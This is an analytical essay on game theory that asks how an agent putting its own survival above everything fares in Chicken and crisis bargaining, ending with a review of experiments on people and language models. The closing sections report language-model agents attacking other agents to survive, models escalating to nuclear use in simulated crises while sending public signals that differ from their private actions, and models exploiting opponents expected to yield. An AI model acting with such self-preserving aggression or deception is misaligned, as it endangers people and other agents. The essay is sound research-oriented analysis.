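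If the defender is initially more pessimistic than that, weak and tough challengers both escalate, which game theorists call pooling, and the defender gives in. If the defender is less pessimistic, weak challengers bluff only some of the time. When half of all challengers are tough, for example, a weak one escalates a quarter of the time. A defender who sees an escalation then thinks the challenger is 80% likely to be tough, and resists half the time. Weak challengers must sometimes bluff in equilibrium. If they never did, escalation would prove toughness and the defender would always concede, so a weak challenger would want to escalate.

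A survival-first challenger could play the weak role in this game and sometimes win outright. War starts only if the challenger chooses to attack, so a failed bluff leads at worst to a humiliating retreat. If escalation could start a war by accident, the agent would escalate only if doing nothing was at least as dangerous.

Slantchev also notes that it can be hard to expose a weak opponent in public. A government may have satellite photographs showing how few missiles its opponent has, but the opponent can reply that the government would have claimed this even if it were false. A rival that has discovered the agent's priority may therefore have trouble convincing anyone else.

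### Probing

In the simultaneous game, the rival had to choose between swerving and risking everything. If it can create a small danger first, it can find out which kind of opponent it faces at much less risk. Suppose it takes a step that carries a 0.1% risk of a crash. If a crash would reduce its payoff by 10, this step lowers its average payoff by about 0.01. A survival-first agent yields at once. A tough opponent holds on, and the rival then swerves.

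The table compares the rival's average payoffs, assuming that it runs the 0.1% risk against everyone it probes.

| Share of opponents that are survival-first | Rival always swerves | Rival always goes straight | Rival probes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.89 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −4.5 | −0.01 |
| 10% | −0.9 | −8.9 | −0.81 |
| 1% | −0.990 | −9.89 | −0.989 |

Probing beats swerving whenever more than about 0.9% of opponents are survival-first. If the risk is one in a million, probing is worthwhile even if only one opponent in 100,000 is survival-first.

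A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare uses brinkmanship as an example of how players can learn about each other without being fooled. Those who don't give in are the least afraid of disaster or the keenest to win, and imitating them would be too risky for anyone else. An ordinary player whose loss from a crash is below 1,999 would accept the 0.1% risk to win, so an opponent that yields to it is either survival-first or extraordinarily cautious, and the rival can press it the same way in either case.

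The table assumes that the rival is already in a contest and gets −1 if it gives way. A rival that could have left the agent alone, for a payoff of 0, has more to lose from a failed probe. If it would have to back down publicly, it should probe only if slightly more than half of its opponents would yield. An agent that hides its priority may therefore escape some challenges. But the rival may be able to probe quietly, for example by moving a patrol slightly closer to the border and recalling it without comment. It then loses only the 0.01 if the probe fails, so probing is worthwhile if about 1% of opponents would yield.

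The agent will hold on through a probe if revealing its priority would be more dangerous than the probe itself. Suppose that revealing it would lead to fifty further crises, each with a 0.01% risk of a fatal accident, and that holding on once would prevent them. Those crises carry a total risk of about 0.5%, so the agent holds on through a probe with a 0.1% risk and appears tough. The rival can still expose it with a probe that carries a 0.6% risk, at an average loss of about 0.06.

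In Powell's 2003 model, two states in effect bid against each other in risk. A reputation for toughness helps an ordinary state because its opponent is then willing to run less risk, so the state can press somewhat harder. A survival-first agent always bids zero, so it can't press harder, and any positive bid from its opponent beats it. Seeming tough therefore helps it only if the opponent is deterred from bidding at all.

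### Contests of money and patience

Pretending to be tough is easier when a fight costs only money. In the chain-store paradox, a firm gives in to every challenger because challengers know it has no reason to fight in the last round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, add a small chance that the firm enjoys fighting.

In one version of the game, a challenger gets 0 by staying out of the firm's market, ½ if it enters and the firm gives way, and −½ if it enters and the firm fights. The firm loses 1 in a fight, gets 0 by giving way, and earns more than 1 if the challenger stays out. Challengers stay out as long as more than ten of them remain, even if they see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm enjoys fighting.

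Challengers stay out because even a weak firm would fight. A tough firm never gives way, so giving way even once would prove that the firm was weak, and every later challenger would then enter. The weak firm would lose more from that than the 1 it loses by fighting today. It starts to give way some of the time only near the end, when it has little left to protect, and challengers start to enter only then.

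If fighting cannot destroy a survival-first firm, the firm behaves exactly like Kreps and Wilson's weak firm. Because all its options are equally safe, it chooses by payoff and fights to protect its reputation. But if a price war carried any risk of destroying the firm, and giving way carried none, it would give way to the first challenger. A challenger that expected this would stay out only if it thought the firm was more than 50% likely to be tough, compared with 0.1% before. Kreps and Wilson find the same 50% threshold for a weak firm that cares very little about its future profits.

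The economist Paul Milgrom remarked that a firm's reputation for fighting can survive even after every challenger has learned that the firm is weak. Each challenger may be unsure whether the others know, so it expects the firm to fight to impress them, and stays out. Where fighting is safe, a survival-first agent could keep its reputation in the same way after each rival had separately learned its secret, but a public announcement would end that reputation.

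Kreps and Wilson describe the game as "chicken" when the challenger, like the firm, can hide whether it is tough. A tough challenger profits from entering even if the firm fights, and each side tries to pass for tough. In every round, a weak player either gives in, with a small probability, or dares the other to go on. It loses money each round it holds out, but giving in means conceding the rest of the game. Two weak players may both lose money for a long time before one gives in. An agent that puts survival first can play this game as well as any other, as long as it loses only money by holding out.

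In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) apply the idea to two people dividing something of value. Each may be an obstinate type who never changes a demand, which gives flexible bargainers a reason to pretend to be obstinate. Levin (2006) explains in his notes on the model, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, that earlier models depended heavily on who made offers and how often. In Abreu and Gul's model, these details stop mattering once both sides can make offers frequently. Each side then waits for the other to concede, as in a war of attrition. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer report a laboratory version in which people did imitate the obstinate types that the experimenters had introduced.

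As obstinate types become very rare, the delay disappears. If those types are also varied enough, *Bargaining and reputation* shows that the more patient player does better, with payoffs inversely proportional to the players' rates of time preference. If one player's payoff loses 5% of its value for each year of waiting and the other's loses 10%, the first gets about two-thirds and the second one-third. The split doesn't depend on courage, so a patient survival-first agent could get the larger share. But if each day of waiting added some risk of death, the agent would behave as if it were infinitely impatient, and by the same formula its share would shrink to nothing.

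### Hidden resolve on both sides

When each state is unsure of the other's resolve, the more resolute one may lose. In Powell's 1988 model, greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail and leave it worse off on average. Giving a potential challenger more to lose by disturbing the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. Crises are less likely when the two sides' interests conflict severely.

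An example simpler than Powell's model shows how the less resolute side can win. A crash has a payoff of −100 for Anna and −10 for Ben, so she would run a risk of just under 2% to win and he would run one of about 18%. But Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that Anna is a type who never yields. Anna holds on at a 1% risk of a crash. Ben can now yield, for a payoff of −1, or hold on at a 5% risk in the hope that she will yield next. Holding on would give him about −1.07 on average, since he would probably have to yield later anyway, so he yields now. Anna's average payoff from holding on is −0.01, far better than the −1 she would have got by yielding.

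Anna wins because Ben misjudges her and because she is willing to run the 1% risk. A survival-first agent in her place would yield whatever Ben believed. Concealing their resolve can help timid players win only if they are willing to accept at least a little risk.

### When tough agents can prove their toughness

The agent can conceal its priority only if tough players don't prove their toughness, because once they can, players who offer no proof begin to look weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace this result, called unravelling, to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Under a range of conditions, players who can disclose verifiable information end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything.

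Suppose a rival meets four kinds of opponent in equal numbers, with critical risks of 18%, 10%, 2% and zero. Each can prove its critical risk, and the rival treats anyone who stays silent as an average member of the silent group. If everyone stays silent, that average is 7.5%, so the opponents at 18% gain by proving theirs. The average among the rest then falls to 4%, which gives those at 10% a reason to do the same. That lowers the average to 1%, so those at 2% also gain by proving theirs. Only the survival-first agents remain silent, and the rival can identify them by their silence.

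A survival-first agent stays hidden if the rival can't be sure that a tough opponent could have proved its toughness. In the simultaneous game, suppose 60% of opponents are tough and 40% are survival-first. If half of the tough ones have proof and show it, about 43% of the silent opponents are tough, and a rival that would lose 10 in a crash still swerves. If 95% of the tough ones have proof and show it, only about 7% of the silent opponents are tough, and the rival goes straight. A survival-first agent therefore benefits from anything that makes toughness hard to prove. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention costs of disclosure as another reason why unravelling can fail.

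Tough opponents may also have no reason to prove that they are tough. If a rival already swerves for silent opponents, they win without proof, so they gain from proof only if some rivals are bolder. For example, if 15% of silent opponents are tough, a rival that would lose 10 in a crash swerves, but one that would lose 5 goes straight. A tough opponent would rather warn the bolder rival.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases where the informed side would lose by being fully understood. The typical example is a contractor whose employer, on learning the true costs, would pay just enough to keep the work going. Full disclosure is then only one possible result. The payoffs possible in equilibrium are almost the same as those possible if the informed side could commit in advance to a rule about what to reveal. But in some equilibria the informed side does worse than if it had no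 evidence. A survival-first agent resembles the contractor, because a rival that fully understood it would leave it only what it needs to survive. Having evidence about itself could therefore harm the agent, since the rival might demand to see it.

### Disclosure with conditions

Sometimes a player cannot prove one thing without revealing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries in a dispute over territory. The first proposes a division, and the second accepts it or goes to war. The second may be strong or weak, and it also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors measuring its strength would also learn where the weak point is.

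Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins. A strong second country wins a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, so the strong one will fight rather than accept less than 0.6, and the weak one rather than accept less than 0.2. If the first country thinks the second is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, it does best by offering 0.2. A strong second country then goes to war, although both countries would prefer many peaceful divisions to war. It keeps the inspectors out because letting them in would only raise the offer to 0.6, which is no better for it than war, and would show the first country where to make a sneak attack.

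DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a device that discloses information only if the other side's device meets certain conditions. The second country could agree to inspection if the first had bound itself to offer a strong opponent 0.7 and not to exploit the weak point. Each would then get 0.1 more than it would from war. If either side submitted a different device, the other would keep its information secret and punish the deviator. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect to secure, given what it knows, if the others punished it as harshly as they could. These outcomes include all the efficient ones, in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

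The devices could be computer programs that read or simulate one another. To stop two programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. Sharing a program's code might also expose the secret it is supposed to guard. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices permit. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents. They say that neither AI systems nor human institutions are yet transparent enough, or good enough at conditional commitments, for this to work.

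A survival-first agent could submit a device that plays on its behalf and reveals its priority only to rivals that have agreed to settle disputes by tossing a coin. The device would have to punish rivals that refuse, which in Chicken means going straight. The agent would not submit such a device if there was any chance of a refusal and yielding was safer. Without the punishment, a rival has no reason to accept a coin toss when it can win by testing whether the agent will swerve. Conditional disclosure is more useful if the agent can punish refusal without endangering itself, for example by refusing to trade.

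### What evolution favours

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) study which preferences survive when players act on their preferences but their actual payoffs determine how fast those preferences spread. If players can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give the players a higher average payoff if everyone used it.

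In Chicken, a hidden priority on survival can do quite well by this test. Suppose a population contains only survival-first agents and tough ones, nobody can tell them apart, and a crash has a payoff of −10. When tough agents make up less than 10% of the population, they do better than survival-first agents, so their share grows. Above 10%, they crash into each other too often and their share shrinks. The population settles at 90% survival-first and 10% tough, with both types averaging −0.1.

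The outcome changes if preferences are visible. Suppose a few observant players enter, who are ordinary except that they can recognise the other types. They go straight against survival-first agents and swerve against tough ones, so at first they average +0.8 and spread quickly. Once survival-first agents are rare, they meet almost only observant and tough players, and get −1 each time. Observant players average about −0.2 if they play the mixed equilibrium among themselves and about 11% of the population is tough, so the survival-first agents die out.

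The efficient outcome in Chicken is for everyone to swerve, which gives everyone 0. A group of only survival-first agents achieves this, apart from occasional mistakes, but cannot defend it against a newcomer that always goes straight and wins every time. Players who swerve for each other but go straight against recognisable intruders could keep such newcomers out. A survival-first agent would refuse to help them, since helping would mean risking a crash.

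In these models, preferences spread when their owners leave more descendants, but a survival-first agent cares only about its own chance of staying alive. So preferences that die out may still be the ones that keep their owner alive longest.

### Whether the agent wants to hide

Hiding the priority is also dangerous, because a rival that doesn't know whether the agent is about to attack may attack first out of fear. If an agent that hides its priority faces a 2% chance of such an attack, and the attack would kill it half the time, hiding carries a 1% risk of death. If revealing the priority removed that fear but led thirty more rivals to make demands, each with a 0.02% risk of a fatal accident, the total risk would be about 0.6%. With these numbers, a survival-first agent would rather reveal its priority. It would conceal the priority only if openness attracted more than about fifty extra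 rivals.

An ordinary player that loses 10 in a crash would hide in either case, because thirty concessions at −1 each are far worse for it than a 1% risk of a crash. The survival-first agent doesn't count harmless concessions, so it may stop hiding just when hiding protects its property.

Openness can also prevent crises caused by doubt about which side has more resolve, because rivals have no need to test an agent known to have none. A partly revealed priority may be worse than one that is fully hidden or fully known, because it tempts rivals to press while leaving them unsure when the agent will yield. Similarly, in Powell's 1988 model, reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable.

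To reassure a rival, an agent must show more than that it puts its survival first, because such an agent would strike first if it thought waiting was more dangerous. The rival has reason to relax only if it can also see that waiting is safer for the agent, for instance because the agent's weapons for retaliation are well protected.

Words alone may not convince anyone, since a government planning a surprise attack would also say it was harmless. The MIT lecture quotes Sun Tzu's remark that apparent weakness can come from strength. A concession is better evidence, because a tough player would not have made it. In Kreps and Wilson's game, after a single concession, no later show of toughness convinces anyone. The agent can thus reveal its priority whenever it likes but may never be able to conceal it again. If it can't tell whether revealing or concealing is safer, it has some reason to keep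 the secret for now, unless a frightened rival might attack before the agent decides.

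## What experiments and crisis records show about cautious players

No published study appears to have tested an agent that puts survival above everything else, so all the evidence on how one would fare is indirect. It comes from people who risked small amounts of money, governments that cared about much besides survival, and computer programs that lost nothing real in a collision.

### People in the laboratory

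Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who ran some of the first experiments on Chicken, reported in 1966 that people swerved more often when the penalty for a crash was larger. This fits the idea that fear of the crash makes players yield. But the penalty rose for both players, and the mixed equilibrium also predicts more swerving in that case, because each player's chance of going straight depends on the *other* player's loss. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to raise only one player's penalty and see which player swerved more.

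A later experiment compared a single decision with a drawn-out contest. In *The long road to nowhere* (Nottingham University Business School, 2012), the economist Swee-Hoon Chuah describes hundreds of volunteers playing in pairs for small cash prizes, with each player choosing to back down or carry on. Some played one round of Chicken, while others played an "escalation" game of up to four rounds, in which the gap between winner and loser grew until the payoffs matched those of the single round.

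In the single round, 37% of players carried on, compared with 79% in the last round of the escalation game. If partners chose independently, both would carry on and crash in about 14% of pairs in the single round and 62% in the last round.

Chuah suggests that the players got used to danger that grew in small steps. But the players in the last round had already carried on three times, so the cautious ones had probably left, which could explain the whole difference. Suppose 47% of people carry on 79% of the time in any round, and the rest always back down at the first chance. Then about 37% of all players carry on in a single round, and 79% of those who reach the last round do, although nobody's attitude to danger has changed.

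A survival-first agent facing a real danger would leave at the start. The 79% is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave, though good evidence about the opponents it would meet if it stayed in to the end.

Experiments with pairs of volunteers also leave out the fact that in many real disputes each side is a group. Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996), in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, proposed a game to model military conflicts and strikes, in which players face another team and their own teammates in Chicken at the same time. Teammates who knew that one member put survival first could leave that member to yield. The member could then lose to its own side as well as to the rival team.

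### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

Two statistical studies from 2013 reach apparently opposite conclusions about nuclear threats. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairings of opposed nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. He argues that such a state would suffer less in a nuclear war and so will run more risk of one. In Chicken, this corresponds to a player who loses less in a crash and so has a higher critical risk, the greatest chance of a crash the player will accept rather than swerve.

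In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change their behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing disputed territory, and that using them to punish an opponent would harm the state that made the threat too much for the threat to be believable.

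The studies' results differ partly because they use different comparisons and definitions of success. Kroenig compared nuclear-armed states with each other and counted a state as successful if it got what it wanted from the crisis, which could include resisting a demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear-armed states with all other states that made threats, and counted a threat as successful only when the target gave in. A large arsenal could help a state resist demands without helping it force concessions from others.

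If most governments put survival first, nuclear threats should have succeeded nearly every time, at least where giving in was safe. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result is therefore good evidence that most governments do not put survival first, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a government that did.

Records of crises may also leave out the most cautious governments. In Powell's auction of risk, a side known to have less resolve backs down before a crisis begins. Suppose a state wants something from 100 others, and 50 agree when asked privately. The state threatens the remaining 50, and 10 of them give in. A list of threats would show a success rate of 20%, although the state got what it wanted from 60 of the 100. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for such selection effects, but unrecorded concessions are hard to correct for.

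### Learners that dislike losses

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated Chicken between different kinds of player, using the same payoffs as here and a crash penalty of 10. No people or language models took part. One kind of player, which the paper calls an AI, learned by trial and error to maximise its average payoff. Another, a "learning human", learned in a similar way but chose according to prospect theory, a psychological model of how people judge risks. This player weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and gave too much weight to small probabilities.

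Aversion to losses sounds like a mild form of putting survival first, but in Chicken yielding is a loss as well. If the player measures gains and losses from zero, the paper's formula turns a payoff of −1 into −2.25 and a payoff of −10 into about −17.1. The critical risk is then

(1 + 2.25) / (1 + 17.1), or about 18%,

which is almost the same as for an ordinary player. Adding the exaggerated small probabilities lowers it to about 10%, the critical risk of an ordinary player with a crash cost of about 18. The loss-averse learner is somewhat more cautious than its opponent, but nowhere near a critical risk of zero.

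In the simulation, the AI had no clear advantage over the loss-averse learner. When the two played 50,000 rounds without remembering earlier ones, the learner did better under two of the three methods for setting the point from which it measured gains and losses.

A third kind of player, the "aware human", knew the payoffs and did not learn. It assumed that its opponent would make the best reply to whatever it did, so it expected +1 from going straight and −1 from swerving, and went straight every time. Both kinds of learner learned to swerve against it. When two aware humans met, they crashed in every round and got −10 each. Both results match the theory of commitment.

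Learners that could remember the last two rounds often did better together. Under two of the three methods, their average payoffs settled near zero, even in some pairings where each swerved only about 60% of the time. Two players choosing independently at that rate would crash in 16% of rounds and average −1.6, so the learners had apparently found a way to avoid going straight in the same round. A survival-first agent could not join such an arrangement, because it would have to go straight in some rounds and trust the other to swerve.

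### Language models in Chicken scenarios

Experiments with language models come closer to real decisions because the models respond to crises described in words. All the studies below used models that their developers have since replaced.

The largest set of results on Chicken comes from *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They took risks from a public catalogue of AI dangers and had a language model turn them into 1,535 short scenarios, 379 of which have the structure of Chicken. They asked 15 models what each side should do. In most tests, each model in effect played against itself, choosing separately for the two sides. Both sides swerved in 77% of the Chicken scenarios, but the rate varied greatly between models. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the first two.

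| Model | Both swerve | Only one swerves | Crash or unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | about 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 13% | 10% |

A second test makes it less likely that the cautious models swerved out of a general willingness to cooperate. In this test, the models saw only a table of payoffs, without the stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, Claude 4.5 Opus had cooperated with itself in 98% of the stories, but it never did so with the table alone. In Chicken, its score for reaching the best combined payoff rose slightly, from 92% to 94%. So the size of the crash payoff seems to be enough to make it swerve, even without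 any mention of a disaster.

That still doesn't make it a survival-first player, since an ordinary player behaves differently only when the other side is almost certain to swerve.

Cobben and colleagues tested nearly this case with six models. They told each side that the other had signed a binding contract to swerve, with heavy penalties for breaking it. Crashes rose from 6% to 38%. They rose to 26% when the other side had only sent a message that it intended to swerve. Both sides received such news, which gave each a reason to go straight. A survival-first agent would have kept swerving, because the other side could still go straight despite its contract or message.

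This is also the most direct evidence that opponents exploit a player known to swerve. The models became much more aggressive once they expected the other side to give way, even though nobody had told them to take advantage of it. They did so on the basis of a message alone, which suggests that a reputation for putting survival first could harm an agent as much as proof that it does.

The benchmark doesn't show how much such a player would lose over time. Every scenario is a single decision, and neither side can create a small risk and wait for the other's response. The models also advised a fictional official or manager, so the disaster would have happened to somebody other than the models.

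### Language models that could die

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment in which the models' own characters were at risk. Eight models controlled agents on a grid, where moving and staying alive used energy and an agent that ran out died. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

In one test, researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. In half of the conditions, the path crossed a poison zone, and the researchers warned that an agent that stepped on it would soon die. The table shows how often each model carried out the task.

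| Model | Safe path | Through poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

An agent that put survival first would never have entered the poison. Even the models that entered it least often did so in a third of their attempts, and three models did so every time. GPT-4o-mini's result is hard to interpret because it also failed half the time on the safe path. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six attempts per condition, so 33% probably means two out of six.

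A second test put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food in the area. An agent that killed the other took its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. One agent said, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." This resembles the harbour and the surprise attack, where putting survival first makes agents dangerous because each can live longer at the other's expense.

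The attacks depended heavily on wording. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested. If survival were an agent's absolute priority, the added sentence would not reduce its attacks unless it convinced the agent that its life was no longer at stake.

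### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer contests in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

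These accidents are trembles (unintended moves), so a leader who put survival first would have looked for the safest way out from the start. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and the conflict sped up when both sides had shown that they meant what they said.

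The results hint that restraint can lead to defeat. Payne describes one model, evidently GPT-5.2 judging by its record, as passive when the crisis had no deadline but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline made defeat imminent. The win rates imply that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one.

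This fits the prediction that a restrained player loses to one that keeps pressing. But four games is a small sample, and GPT-5.2's opponents may have won through better judgement or deception rather than because GPT-5.2 was avoiding war. The reversal under deadlines also shows that GPT-5.2's restraint was not a fixed priority. A survival-first agent facing a deadline would escalate only if defeat was more likely to kill it than escalation was.

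GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the two studies. When it chose for both sides in the Chicken scenarios, both swerved 97% of the time, but it never withdrew in the simulated crises. One likely reason is that the Chicken scenarios describe the disaster in advance and leave only a safe option and an aggressive one, whereas a leader in Payne's simulation can step down to a lower level of violence without conceding anything. The danger in the simulation also builds up over many turns, as it did for the volunteers in Nottingham. A model that reliably swerves when facing a single choice may therefore still accept a long series of small risks, whereas a survival-first agent would refuse the first one.
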